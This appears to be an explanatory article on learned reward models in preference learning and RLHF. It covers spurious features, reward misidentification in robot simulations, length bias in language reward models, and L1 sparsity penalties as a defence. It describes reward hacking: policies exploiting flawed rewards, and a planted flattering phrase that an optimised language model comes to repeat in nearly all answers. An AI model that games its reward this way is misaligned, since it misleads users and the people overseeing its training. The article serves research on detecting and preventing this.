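# Sparse layers in learned reward models as a defence against spurious correlations

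## Learning a reward from comparisons, and the proposal to make it sparse

A reward model is a neural network that learns from human judgements to score behaviour. Developers use the score to train or select a policy, the rule by which a robot, a game-playing program or a language model picks its next action. The method is called preference learning or, when the score is used for reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Early work applied it to simulated control problems, and ChatGPT made it famous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one of several stages in training current language models.

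A reward model can learn to reward features unrelated to what people wanted. One proposed defence is to make a layer of the network sparse, so that the score depends on only a few features, in the hope that these are the ones people cared about.

### Why learn a reward at all

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. In a video game, the score can often serve as the reward, but for most other tasks someone has to design one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function. A rough attempt often produces a robot that earns a lot of reward without doing what the person wanted.

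A person cannot easily demonstrate how a machine with many joints and a nonhuman body should move. Nor can a person score everything the machine does, since training may take thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people for a modest number of comparisons and trained a network on them to provide the reward in people's place. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing.

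### From a comparison to a score

Reacher is a standard simulated test in which a robot arm should bring its fingertip to a target. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to favour the clip where the fingertip stayed closer to the target. The true reward is the standard the rater actually uses to judge clips. Researchers know it exactly only in simulated experiments, where a program with a hand-written reward replaces the rater.

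The arm moves under its current policy, and software cuts the recording into clips a second or two long. A rater watches two clips and marks one as better, calls a tie, or says that they cannot be compared, in which case the pair is discarded. Christiano's raters typically took three to five seconds per comparison. With a language model, the rater compares two responses to the same prompt.

The reward model gives every moment of a clip a score, and the scores add up to a total, R(A) for clip A and R(B) for clip B. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the totals into a probability that the rater prefers A:

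P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose that clip A gets −1.5 and clip B gets −3. Then exp(−1.5) is about 0.223, exp(−3) is about 0.050, and the probability that A is preferred is 0.223 / 0.273, or 0.82. Scores of 98.5 and 97 also give 0.82 because, as Lambert points out, only the difference between the scores matters. Chess ratings work the same way, with predictions depending only on the gap between two players' ratings.

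Training compares this prediction with the label. The cross-entropy loss for a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.82, about 0.2. If the rater chose B, it is −log 0.18, about 1.7, and the training algorithm changes the network to narrow or reverse the gap between the two scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. The book also warns against reading too much into the model, which does not require human values to be a single number. Raters sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

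A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy so that its behaviour gets higher scores from the reward model. Christiano and colleagues alternated the steps, collecting new comparisons as the policy improved, while other researchers fit the reward model once and leave it fixed. In both cases the policy trains on the score, so the rater's opinion affects it only through the reward model.

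A comparison carries very little information about the reason for a preference. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of somebody choosing mushrooms. The label records that one mushroom is better than another but not whether colour, shape or weight made it so. The network has to infer the reason from whatever happens to differ between the two.

### Inside a reward network

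The inputs are numbers that describe the behaviour at one moment. For the arm, these might be its joint angles, how fast each joint is turning, the torques its motors apply and the offset from fingertip to target.

The inputs feed a hidden layer made up of units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A common choice of function leaves positive totals unchanged and shrinks negative ones to almost zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed, while activations change with each new input. A second hidden layer processes the first layer's activations in the same way. A linear head then multiplies each activation in the last hidden layer by another weight and adds up the results to give the score.

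These networks can be small. Christiano and colleagues used two hidden layers of 64 units for their simulated robots, and *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used one of 128 units and one of 64. Even so, the latter network has 8,192 weights between its two hidden layers, which allow many odd ways of fitting the labels. For language models, Lambert explains, the usual design puts a small linear head on the final hidden state of an entire pretrained model.

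Regularisation means measures that keep a network from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. The most common measure adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the weights. Christiano and colleagues already did this for a reward model in 2017, using the sum of the squared weights. They tuned the penalty's strength until the loss on held-out comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. The sparsity proposal also penalises a reward model's weights, but it uses a different penalty and has a more ambitious purpose.

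### Closeness, speed and a thermometer

A relevant feature is a property of behaviour on which the true reward depends. For the arm, let it be closeness to the target and nothing else. (The hand-written reward in the simulator, which the Farama Foundation documents, also subtracts a penalty for large actions. Christiano and colleagues removed penalties of that kind, since a person watching a clip cannot see torques.)

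A noise feature is an input that neither affects the true reward nor correlates with the preference labels, such as the reading from a thermometer wired into the arm's inputs. In a small set of comparisons, the better clips may happen to come from warmer afternoons, but this correlation will disappear with more data.

A spurious feature is an input that does not affect the true reward but does correlate with the labels in the training data. Speed is the spurious feature in this example. If the clips come mostly from half-trained policies, those that get near the target may also move faster, and then the faster clip tends to win even though no rater cares about speed. More data of the same kind will not remove this correlation. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, describe much the same danger, in which the learned reward picks up something correlated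 with the reward but not causally connected to it, and the correlation may fail in a new situation. Whether a feature is spurious depends on how the clips were collected. In clips from another source, speed could be uncorrelated with the labels.

The literature has no standard terms for these features. Tien and colleagues distinguish causal features from nuisance variables, but their nuisance variables include both noise and spurious features. This makes it harder to tell what a defence protects against, because a method may handle one well and do nothing about the other.

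To see the problem with speed, suppose the rater prefers clip A to clip B, and a network might learn either of two rewards. One depends only on distance, and the other is speed minus distance.

| Behaviour | Distance | Speed | Distance only (−1.5 × distance) | Mixture (speed − distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Clip B | 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Resting on the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
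| Spinning, away from the target | 3 | 10 | −4.5 | 7 |

Both rewards put clip A ahead by 1.5, so both predict the rater's choice with probability 0.82 and have the same loss. This comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer the right one. But the policy can behave in ways that neither clip shows. It maximises the first reward by resting on the target, while under the second it scores far higher by spinning than by resting.

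A reward network can also fail by using a relevant input in the wrong way. For instance, it may score how far the fingertip has moved to the right when it should score the distance to the target. If the fingertip approaches from the left and stops short in nearly every training clip, the two scores will almost always rank the clips the same way, but a policy that optimises the learned score will move past the target. Removing inputs does not help here, because the misused input is the offset from the target, which a correct reward also needs.

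### Misidentified and misspecified rewards

Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward predicts held-out preferences well but leads to poor behaviour once a policy is optimised for it. Held-out preferences are comparisons kept back from training. Accuracy on them is the usual check on what a model has learned, and a misidentified reward passes it. In their own version of the reaching task, the reward model ordered 96.6% of test pairs correctly, but the arm trained on it folded up and spun.

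Reward misspecification is the wider term, covering any reward, written by hand or learned, that differs from the true reward in ways that matter when a policy optimises it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified whenever it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) traces faulty rewards to both noisy human feedback and hand-made objectives. A programmer who rewards the arm for speed has misspecified the reward, but this is not misidentification because nothing was learned. A network that predicts new comparisons no better than chance is also misspecified, but that failure is easy to notice. Sparse layers are meant for failures that go unnoticed until the policy has been trained.

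### The proposal

The proposal is to train the reward model on a loss with two parts:

total loss = cross-entropy loss + λ × (sum of absolute values)

The second part is an L1 penalty, summed over the weights or activations of a hidden layer and scaled by λ. It drives many of these values to exactly zero, producing a sparse layer, also called a sparse bottleneck, with only a few active or connected units.

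In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024) come close to making the case for this proposal. They imagine a household robot that learns from a person's preferences how to clean a toy room. Besides the information it needs, the robot takes in the noise of children playing, the colours of the toys and the temperature of the room. They argue that most of the information in a human environment is irrelevant to any particular task, and that the reward model should learn to focus on what is relevant. Their own method cuts and regrows connections instead of penalising them, but they describe L1 regularisation as another way to achieve this, by "effectively performing feature selection".

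A reward model with a sparse layer is sparse in the features behind its score, though the score itself may change at every instant. Reinforcement learning researchers usually use "sparse reward" to mean something else, a reward that rarely arrives, such as one that stays at −1 until the fingertip is within five centimetres of the target and only then rises to 0. Such rewards make learning slow, and researchers generally regard them as a nuisance.

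The proposal assumes two things. The first is that the true reward depends on few features. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, give the example of a smartphone buyer who may consider price, camera and interface but ignore where the factory is. They formalise this by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, at most k of which have nonzero weights. Peng and colleagues say they believe real-world rewards are generally "feature sparse", citing earlier work on robots that learn from physical corrections. Both papers start from this assumption, and their examples make it plausible but do not show how often it holds. Peng and colleagues themselves mention people who simply like footballs better than basketballs and have no separate opinion about bounce, colour or size.

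The premise looks weaker for language models. Wang and colleagues argue that truthfulness, helpfulness and safety are high-dimensional and depend on context, and that compressing them into one score is what makes reward models exploitable. They say that superficial properties, such as length or a deferential tone, often survive this compression. Their argument concerns reward models in general, not L1 penalties, but a sparse layer compresses further, so it could do harm if they are right. The premise also depends on what counts as a feature. "Closeness to the target" is one feature if the network receives the distance as an input, but a complicated function of many if it receives joint angles or pixels.

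The second premise is that a penalty on complexity will keep the relevant features and drop the others. In the example of the arm, the distance-only reward has one weight of size 1.5, while the mixture has two of size 1, which sum to 2. Both fit the comparison equally well, so the L1 penalty selects the distance-only reward. But this result depends on the units. If speed is measured in units that make its numbers four times as large, a weight of 0.75 on speed alone fits the rater's choice just as well, with half the penalty of the correct, distance-only reward.

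## How a reward network comes to rely on irrelevant features

A reward network can come to rely on an irrelevant feature because the comparisons give it no reason not to. Take a reward model with only two weights, a for closeness to the target and b for speed. (Closeness is distance with the sign reversed, so 0 is the best value.) The loss for a pair of clips depends only on the difference between their totals:

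R(A) − R(B) = a × (difference in closeness) + b × (difference in speed)

Now suppose that the arms in the training clips always move faster the closer they get, so that, in suitable units, the two differences are equal in every pair. Writing d for the shared difference gives

R(A) − R(B) = (a + b) × d

The two weights now affect the loss only through their sum. If a sum of 1.5 fits the rater's choices best, then a = 1.5 with b = 0 has the same loss as a = 0 with b = 1.5, or a = 5 with b = −3.5. Held-out comparisons from the same policies follow the same equation, so accuracy on them is identical too. Statisticians call such weights non-identifiable.

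The learned weights then depend on the training method. Gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount at every step, so a model that starts with both at zero ends with both at 0.75. The usual penalty on squared weights leads to the same split, because the penalty is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125 for equal weights and 1.5² = 2.25 when all the weight is on closeness.

A policy can change speed without changing the other features, which doesn't happen in the clips. Each extra unit of speed then adds 0.75 to the score and nothing to the true reward. The spinning arm from the earlier example would score 5.25, while an arm resting on the target would score 0.

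Real correlations are looser than this. Clips in which a slow arm gets close or a fast one misses are evidence about which feature matters, and enough of them can bring b down. But a small error in b adds very little to the training loss. If speeds in the training data differ by about one unit, a stray weight of 0.1 changes the predicted gap between two clips by about 0.1, which reverses their order only when they are nearly tied. At a speed of 100, the same weight adds 10 to the score.

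### High accuracy, failed policies

Tien and colleagues studied this failure in simulation, on Reacher and several other tasks, including Feeding, in which a robot arm carries a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and Itch Scratching, in which it scratches a spot on a person's arm. To get clips of varying quality, they took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced a varying share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. A program then compared the clips by their true reward, so the labels in the main experiment contained no mistakes. The network's inputs included all the information the true reward depended on.

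The largest training set had 52,326 comparisons, and the smaller ones had 7,140 and 780. Two ordinary defences against overfitting were already in place. Weight decay kept the weights small, and early stopping ended training once the loss on a validation set had failed to improve for ten passes through the data. Tien and colleagues then ran a million steps of reinforcement learning on the learned reward and, separately, on the true reward. These are the results for the largest training set, averaged over three runs:

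| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward | Learned score of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score in every task. This rules out the explanation that reinforcement learning failed to find the behaviour the reward favours, so a better learning algorithm would not have helped. A fourth task, Lunar Lander, showed the same pattern.

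HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, was the only task on which more comparisons corrected the misidentified reward. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward ranked the worse policy above the better one. With the largest training set, it ranked them correctly, giving the better policy 816 and the worse one 191. The policy trained on it still succeeded only 33.0% of the time, against 86.0% for the policy trained on the true reward, because reinforcement learning failed to optimise the learned reward. Tien and colleagues attribute the improvement in ranking to the simplicity of HalfCheetah's true reward, which, unlike those of the other tasks, depends almost entirely on a single feature, forward speed, that was also one of the inputs.

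### A wrong feature, and a right feature used wrongly

The Reacher arm spins because the reward network relies on a spurious feature, the speed of the arm's joints. In the training clips, high reward went with slightly higher joint speeds, so the network learned to add a little to the score for speed. The spinning arm then reached speeds that never appeared in the clips, and the network added a lot to its score.

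Tien and colleagues tested this explanation by removing inputs that the true reward did not use, such as joint angles and joint speeds. Performance improved drastically, then fell almost linearly as they put more of these inputs back. Accuracy on test pairs also rose slightly after the removal, so the clips must have held some evidence against the irrelevant inputs that the network had not fully used. This result is the best argument for trying a sparse layer, since a penalty that removed the same inputs would spare researchers from removing them by hand. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure "reward confusion" and tests it on the Confusing Minigrid benchmark.

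In Feeding, removing the irrelevant inputs did not help. Let x be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along one axis, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth, so it contains the term −|x|. In most training clips, the spoon approaches from the front, where x is negative and −|x| equals x, so a network that learns to reward x itself makes no error on those clips. But at x = 0.3, behind the mouth, the true term is −0.3 and the learned term is +0.3, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and beyond.

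Here the network has misused a relevant feature, and it is not obvious that a sparsity penalty would correct that.

The two errors can also occur together. In Itch Scratching, the network rewarded the movement of two joints for its own sake, which made the last part of the arm turn in circles. It also used a signed distance when it should have used an absolute one. Even the Reacher model, the clearest case of a spurious feature, rewarded an increase in one component of the offset to the target when it should have rewarded a decrease.

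### Noisy labels, missing inputs and bigger networks

Tien and colleagues next changed one condition at a time. To test label noise, they simulated raters who chose at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, gave less weight to the earlier part of a clip, skipped a pair when both clips were bad, or answered wrongly 10% of the time. Rewards learned from the Bradley–Terry raters and the skipping raters ordered test pairs at least as accurately as rewards learned from a perfect rater, but produced far worse policies. In one test, the Bradley–Terry rater mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. More comparisons from that rater made the policy worse, although the share of wrong labels stayed about the same.

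The skipping rater made no mistakes, but it left out comparisons between two bad clips. This omission still damaged the policy, which suggests that the range of behaviour in the comparisons matters as well as their correctness.

In the Feeding task, Tien and colleagues tested the effect of missing inputs by hiding the food's location. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and the reward network had put more weight on a joint angle and other inputs unrelated to the true reward. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without the food's location, so that information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. The 97.3% success rate is also far above the 60.3% in the main experiment, so failure in Feeding depends on details of the set-up.

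Larger reward networks gave mixed results. In Feeding with the largest training set, performance rose steadily with network size. In Reacher, it rose and then fell below that of the smallest network. Larger networks generally did worse with the smallest training sets.

In the Itch Scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. Tien and colleagues supplied more data, a larger network, perfect labels and all the necessary inputs, and removed the irrelevant ones, but still got no policy that could scratch. Performance rose sharply only when they added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had just occurred. They suspect that the network relied on a few inputs that correlated with reward throughout a clip, and so never learned a rule in which many inputs matter, each only in certain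 circumstances. If so, any method that favours simple rewards can favour the wrong one.

### What optimisation does to the inputs

All these failures involve distribution shift, in which the network has to score behaviour unlike the behaviour it was trained on. Reinforcement learning produces this shift by itself, because it searches for the behaviour the network scores highest, and the network's largest overestimates are likely to be for behaviour missing from its training data.

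Tien and colleagues measured the shift by training a classifier to distinguish states in the training clips from states the new policy visited. They used its outputs to estimate the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. In Feeding, the divergence was 4.7 when the reward network saw all the relevant inputs and 45.7 when the food was hidden. But a large shift does not always mean a worse reward. Removing the irrelevant inputs in Feeding raised the divergence from 4.7 to 7.0.

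Tien and colleagues tried to discourage the policy from entering unfamiliar states by subtracting the classifier's estimate of unfamiliarity from the reward. They tested four penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10, and performance worsened. They think the policy learned to exploit the classifier too.

Optimisation can also turn a partial correlation into nearly constant behaviour. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in a set of comparisons between language-model answers. It opened the preferred answer in 80% of cases and the rejected answer in the other 20%. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, optimised a policy for it and drew 50 answers to each test prompt. For 92.67% of the prompts, all 50 answers contained the phrase. The starting model had already seen some of the planted data, which may explain part of this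 result. But the figure fell to 19.78% when they used a reward model with an added penalty for depending on the phrase, so the original reward model accounts for much of the effect.

### Why more comparisons may not help

Tien and colleagues write that reward models pick up spurious correlations "especially when learning from limited numbers of preferences". Their results only partly support this. As the number of comparisons grew from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326, success in Feeding rose from 5.7% to 43.7% to 60.3%. Over the same range, success in Reacher rose from 4.0% to 10.0%, but its average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Success in Itch Scratching never exceeded 1.3%.

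The number of comparisons also makes the training sets look more varied than they were. Tien and colleagues paired every clip with every other clip, so the 52,326 comparisons came from only 324 clips, and all the clips for a task were corrupted versions of the same expert's behaviour. The main limitation was the lack of variety in that behaviour. If the robot approaches the mouth from the front in nearly every clip, another million clips from the same source will add very little information about what happens behind the head.

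*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of this reliance in direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For the simple policies in the paper's theory, it amounts to logistic regression on differences between features, so the mathematics is the same as for the two-weight model above. In this theory, a spurious feature can gain weight either because the preferred clips have more of it on average, or because it correlates with the relevant features and takes over some of their weight. The paper then splits the error in a new setting into a part due to having too few comparisons and a part due to the change of setting. Unlimited data from the old setting removes only the first part.

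The theorem assumes that the predicted score differences stay small, and it holds only "generically", so it allows exceptions. In one exception, the rater chooses exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, and the model contains every relevant feature in the right form. The two effects then cancel, and unlimited comparisons bring the weight on speed to zero, as long as speed and closeness are not perfectly correlated. So a spurious feature that keeps its weight with any amount of data is a sign of a perfect correlation, or of a model that is wrong about the rater or the reward. Most real models are wrong about both to some degree.

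The theory does not strictly apply to neural networks, but experiments on them agree with it. Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on artificial comparisons and tested them on pairs in which the spurious correlation was reversed. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, their summary of the work, reports that accuracy on these pairs stayed at about 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons.

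They also trained a small language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as building age and lobby size were only correlated with quality in the training data, at 0.99. The model chose correctly 92% of the time when the correlation held, 74% when it was absent and 64% when it was reversed. A correlation of 0.99 is an extreme test, but an ordinary held-out check would have produced only the 92% figure.

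If the comparisons lack variety, the natural remedy is to collect more of them on the policy's own behaviour as it learns, as Christiano and colleagues did. A rater who sees the arm spinning can then mark it down. Tien and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment. In each of 50 rounds, they added ten new clips from the latest policy and compared them with one another and with the old clips. Test error stayed very low, but the policies remained poor. This shows that new clips don't guarantee a good policy, but one short experiment is weak evidence against the method, and Tien and colleagues still consider it promising.

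### How to detect a misidentified reward

Accuracy on held-out pairs misses the problem, so researchers need other tests, such as checking which inputs affect the score. A saliency map shows the gradient of the score with respect to each input, or how much the score changes when that input changes slightly. Tien and colleagues computed the gradients at every step of a clip and compared them with the range that each input covered. In Reacher, the gradient for joint speed was small, but the enormous range of speeds revealed the problem. In Feeding, the gradient for the spoon's position stayed positive when it should have changed sign as the spoon passed the mouth.

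Hand-made inputs can confirm what a saliency map suggests about how a network works. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell trained a network on a small grid game in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a green block. The agent covers the block when it arrives, and the map suggested that the network's output depended only on whether a green block was visible after the move. When the researchers deleted the block from the picture altogether, the network output a reward of nearly 1, even though there was no block to reach.

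Yet a policy trained on this faulty reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a new version of the game with two blocks. The fault would matter in a game where the agent could destroy the blocks. Saliency maps can raise false alarms because they show what a score depends on but not how a policy will respond to it.

Another test compares the learned reward with the true one directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a measure called the EPIC distance. It first removes differences that cannot affect which policy is best, such as a bonus for entering a promising state that the agent pays back on leaving. It then takes ρ, the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of situations called the coverage distribution:

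EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Rewards that agree perfectly have a distance of 0, unrelated rewards about 0.71 and exactly opposed rewards 1. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true reward a policy can lose by optimising the learned reward. The limit grows as the optimised policies meet a situation more often relative to how often the coverage distribution contains it. If a policy spends time in situations that the distribution leaves out, there is no limit.

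Tien and colleagues encountered this problem. They measured the EPIC distance to the true reward for a small and a large reward network, once over the states in the training clips and once over the states reached during reinforcement learning. The correlations below follow from the formula.

| Reward network | Distance on training states | Correlation | Distance during reinforcement learning | Correlation |
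|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers (128 and 64 units) | 0.233 | 0.89 | 0.598 | 0.28 |
| Three layers (256 units each) | 0.210 | 0.91 | 0.707 | 0.00 |

The larger network looked slightly better on the training states, but its scores had no correlation with the true reward on the states that mattered for the policy. Label noise reversed the ranking in the same way, though by much smaller amounts. When the food was hidden in Feeding, however, the distance was about 0.7 on both sets of states, so the test would have revealed that failure before any policy was trained.

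*STARC* (2023) proves that EPIC does not bound the share of available reward that is lost, which is the loss that usually matters in practice. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that EPIC needs reward values for transitions that may be physically impossible. A more basic limitation is that EPIC needs a true reward to compare with, and one is rarely available outside simulation.

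The remaining test, which is the most direct but often resource-intensive, is to optimise a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. Gleave and colleagues point out that a good reward looks bad if reinforcement learning fails, as in HalfCheetah, and that a bad reward can look good if its faults do not show in the test environment. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy will choose A and pass the test, but it will choose C, the worst outcome, if A becomes unavailable.

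Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that confirming the removal of a bias from a reward model requires some check on the optimised policy. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a bias that has gone from one that has moved to another feature, even if the testers know the true reward of every response. Testers can distinguish the two cases by tracking several features at once in what the optimised policy produces. The researchers examined 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported the necessary evidence.

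### Length in language reward models

Response length is the best-documented example in language models. Longer answers are often more complete, so length tends to correlate with preference, but padding a correct answer does not make it more correct. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) separates length from quality by using three generated answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a concise correct answer, a padded correct answer, and an incorrect answer about as long as the concise one. The correct answers averaged 171 words before padding and 477 after. A reward model that ignored length would score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer was padded.

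None of the five reward models they tested did so. The oldest, built on the language model DeBERTa, performed no better than chance on the mathematics test when the answers were of similar length, but it chose the correct answer at a high rate when padding had made that answer longer. On a separate benchmark of general prompts, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.611 with answer length. The mathematics test is stronger evidence than this correlation because it holds correctness fixed, whereas the longer answers in the benchmark may also have been better.

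Several of the newer models, trained on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, erred in the opposite direction and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found a marked bias against longer answers in an ordinary reward model for mathematics. When they optimised a language model for that reward, its accuracy rose from 80.4% to 85.5% on a set of school problems but fell from 53.3% to 50.1% on a harder set. They think sensitivity to length plausibly contributes to such failures, but they did not isolate its effect.

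Lamparth and colleagues tried suppressing length alone. They trained a language model against one of the newer reward models and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each word fragment in the answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the length penalty, the same training changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy.

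## How an L1 penalty makes a hidden layer sparse

Tien and colleagues knew which inputs to remove from the Reacher network only because they knew the true reward. An L1 penalty is a way to make the choice from the comparisons alone. With n comparisons, the full loss is

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(chosen clip over rejected clip) + λ × Σ |θ|

The first sum runs over the comparisons and uses the Bradley–Terry probability P. The second runs over θ, the numbers the designer has chosen to penalise, which can be weights, activations or even the scores themselves. A larger λ sets more of these numbers to zero but makes the model fit the rater's choices less closely.

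A designer who wants few features would ideally penalise the number of nonzero values. Kolb, Müller and colleagues explain in *Smoothing the Edges* (2023) that this is infeasible in general, because the problem is NP-hard, and that the sum of absolute values is the tightest convex substitute. For a linear model, convexity means that an algorithm that keeps moving downhill reaches the best solution. That guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, but the penalty still produces zeros.

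### Why absolute values give exact zeros

Take a single weight w that the data alone would set to z, and suppose that moving it away from z costs ½(w − z)². Under an L1 penalty, the best weight minimises

½(w − z)² + λ|w|

and the solution is the soft-threshold rule:

w = sign(z) × max(|z| − λ, 0)

The rule moves every weight towards zero by λ, and a weight that reaches zero stays there. With λ = 0.4, a weight of 0.9 becomes 0.5 and a weight of 0.3 becomes 0. A squared penalty of (λ/2)w² instead divides each weight by 1 + λ, so the same two weights shrink to 0.64 and 0.21 but neither reaches zero.

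An L1 penalty can set a weight to exactly zero, which a squared penalty generally doesn't do, because their slopes differ near zero. The squared penalty has a slope of λw, which shrinks with the weight, so even a weak pull from the data can keep the weight above zero. The L1 penalty has a slope of λ however small the weight is, so a pull weaker than λ cannot keep the weight above zero. Larsson and Wallin (2025) give both rules in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* for linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, a condition they say real data almost never meet. With correlated inputs, the pull on each weight depends on the values of the others.

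A reward model uses cross-entropy in place of the squared cost, but the threshold works in the same way. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the pull on one feature's weight is the average, over all comparisons, of

(1 − P) × (feature in chosen clip − feature in rejected clip)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. A comparison that the model already predicts well therefore pulls very little. A weight at zero stays there as long as the average is no larger than λ in size. For the thermometer, the differences cancel out as comparisons accumulate, so a modest λ is enough to exclude it. For speed, they do not cancel if speed helps to predict choices that the other features leave unexplained.

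### What to penalise

The same formula produces different kinds of sparsity depending on what θ stands for.

| Penalised values | Effect of many zeros | What the penalty leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Most moments earn no reward | The other moments' scores can depend on any input |
| Input weights, one by one | Each hidden unit reads few inputs | Different units can read different inputs |
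| Input weights, grouped by feature | Whole inputs drop out | The network can misuse an input that stays |
| Hidden activations | Few units are active at once | Other units can be active at other times, and each can mix inputs |
| Head weights | Few units affect the score | Each of those units can mix inputs |

Of these penalties, the one on scores is the oldest in reward learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, including a constant reward. They therefore look for a reward that makes the expert's action much better than the next best one, and add an L1 penalty on the reward of each state. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) tested this formulation on a 16-by-16 grid in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85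 to the true one, and the best action under it matched the true best action in 94% of squares.

This penalty yields a reward that is usually zero, which is the other meaning of "sparse reward". It would be a poor choice for the arm, whose true reward is a multiple of the distance and so is nonzero almost everywhere. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) draw the same distinction for people inspecting a reward. A reward with few nonzero outputs suits looking at individual moments, while one that depends on few features suits a saliency map.

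*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) uses almost the same formula as the full loss above, but its θ contains an error term for each comparison. Most of these terms become zero, and the rest mark labels that are probably wrong. The method does not restrict the features.

Penalising input weights comes closest to what Tien and colleagues did by hand. Their first hidden layer had 128 units, so an input is removed only if all 128 of its weights are zero. An ordinary L1 penalty does not favour that outcome, because four weights of size 1 add up to 4 whether they belong to one input or to four. A group penalty takes the square root of the sum of squares of each input's weights, then adds the results. The total is √4 = 2 if the four weights belong to one input and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 if they belong to four, so the group penalty favours solutions that drop whole inputs.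 *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) applies this idea to neural networks.

For activations, the sum runs over units and examples. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, penalised the hidden activations of language models in this way to reduce the computation needed to run them, and set over 99% of the activations to zero with negligible loss of performance. The number of active units varied widely between word fragments, and the maximum was often orders of magnitude above the mean. This type of sparsity is also a poor measure of how many units the network uses overall. If three units out of a hundred are active for each example, but different ones each time, the network may still use all hundred units and every input.

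Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton (2019), in *Learning Sparse Representations Incrementally in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured live units and overlap in networks that learned to play two simple simulated games. These networks estimated the value of actions, not a reward, but their last hidden layer of 256 units has the same form. A unit is live if it is active for at least one input. The overlap between two inputs is the number of units active for both, divided by the number of live units. The figures are averages over 500 runs.

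| Game | Penalty | Live units | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catcher | None | 155 | 0.38 |
| Catcher | L1 on weights | 161 | 0.56 |
| Catcher | L1 on activations | 38 | 0.15 |
| Mountain Car | None | 29 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Car | L1 on weights | 208 | 0.45 |
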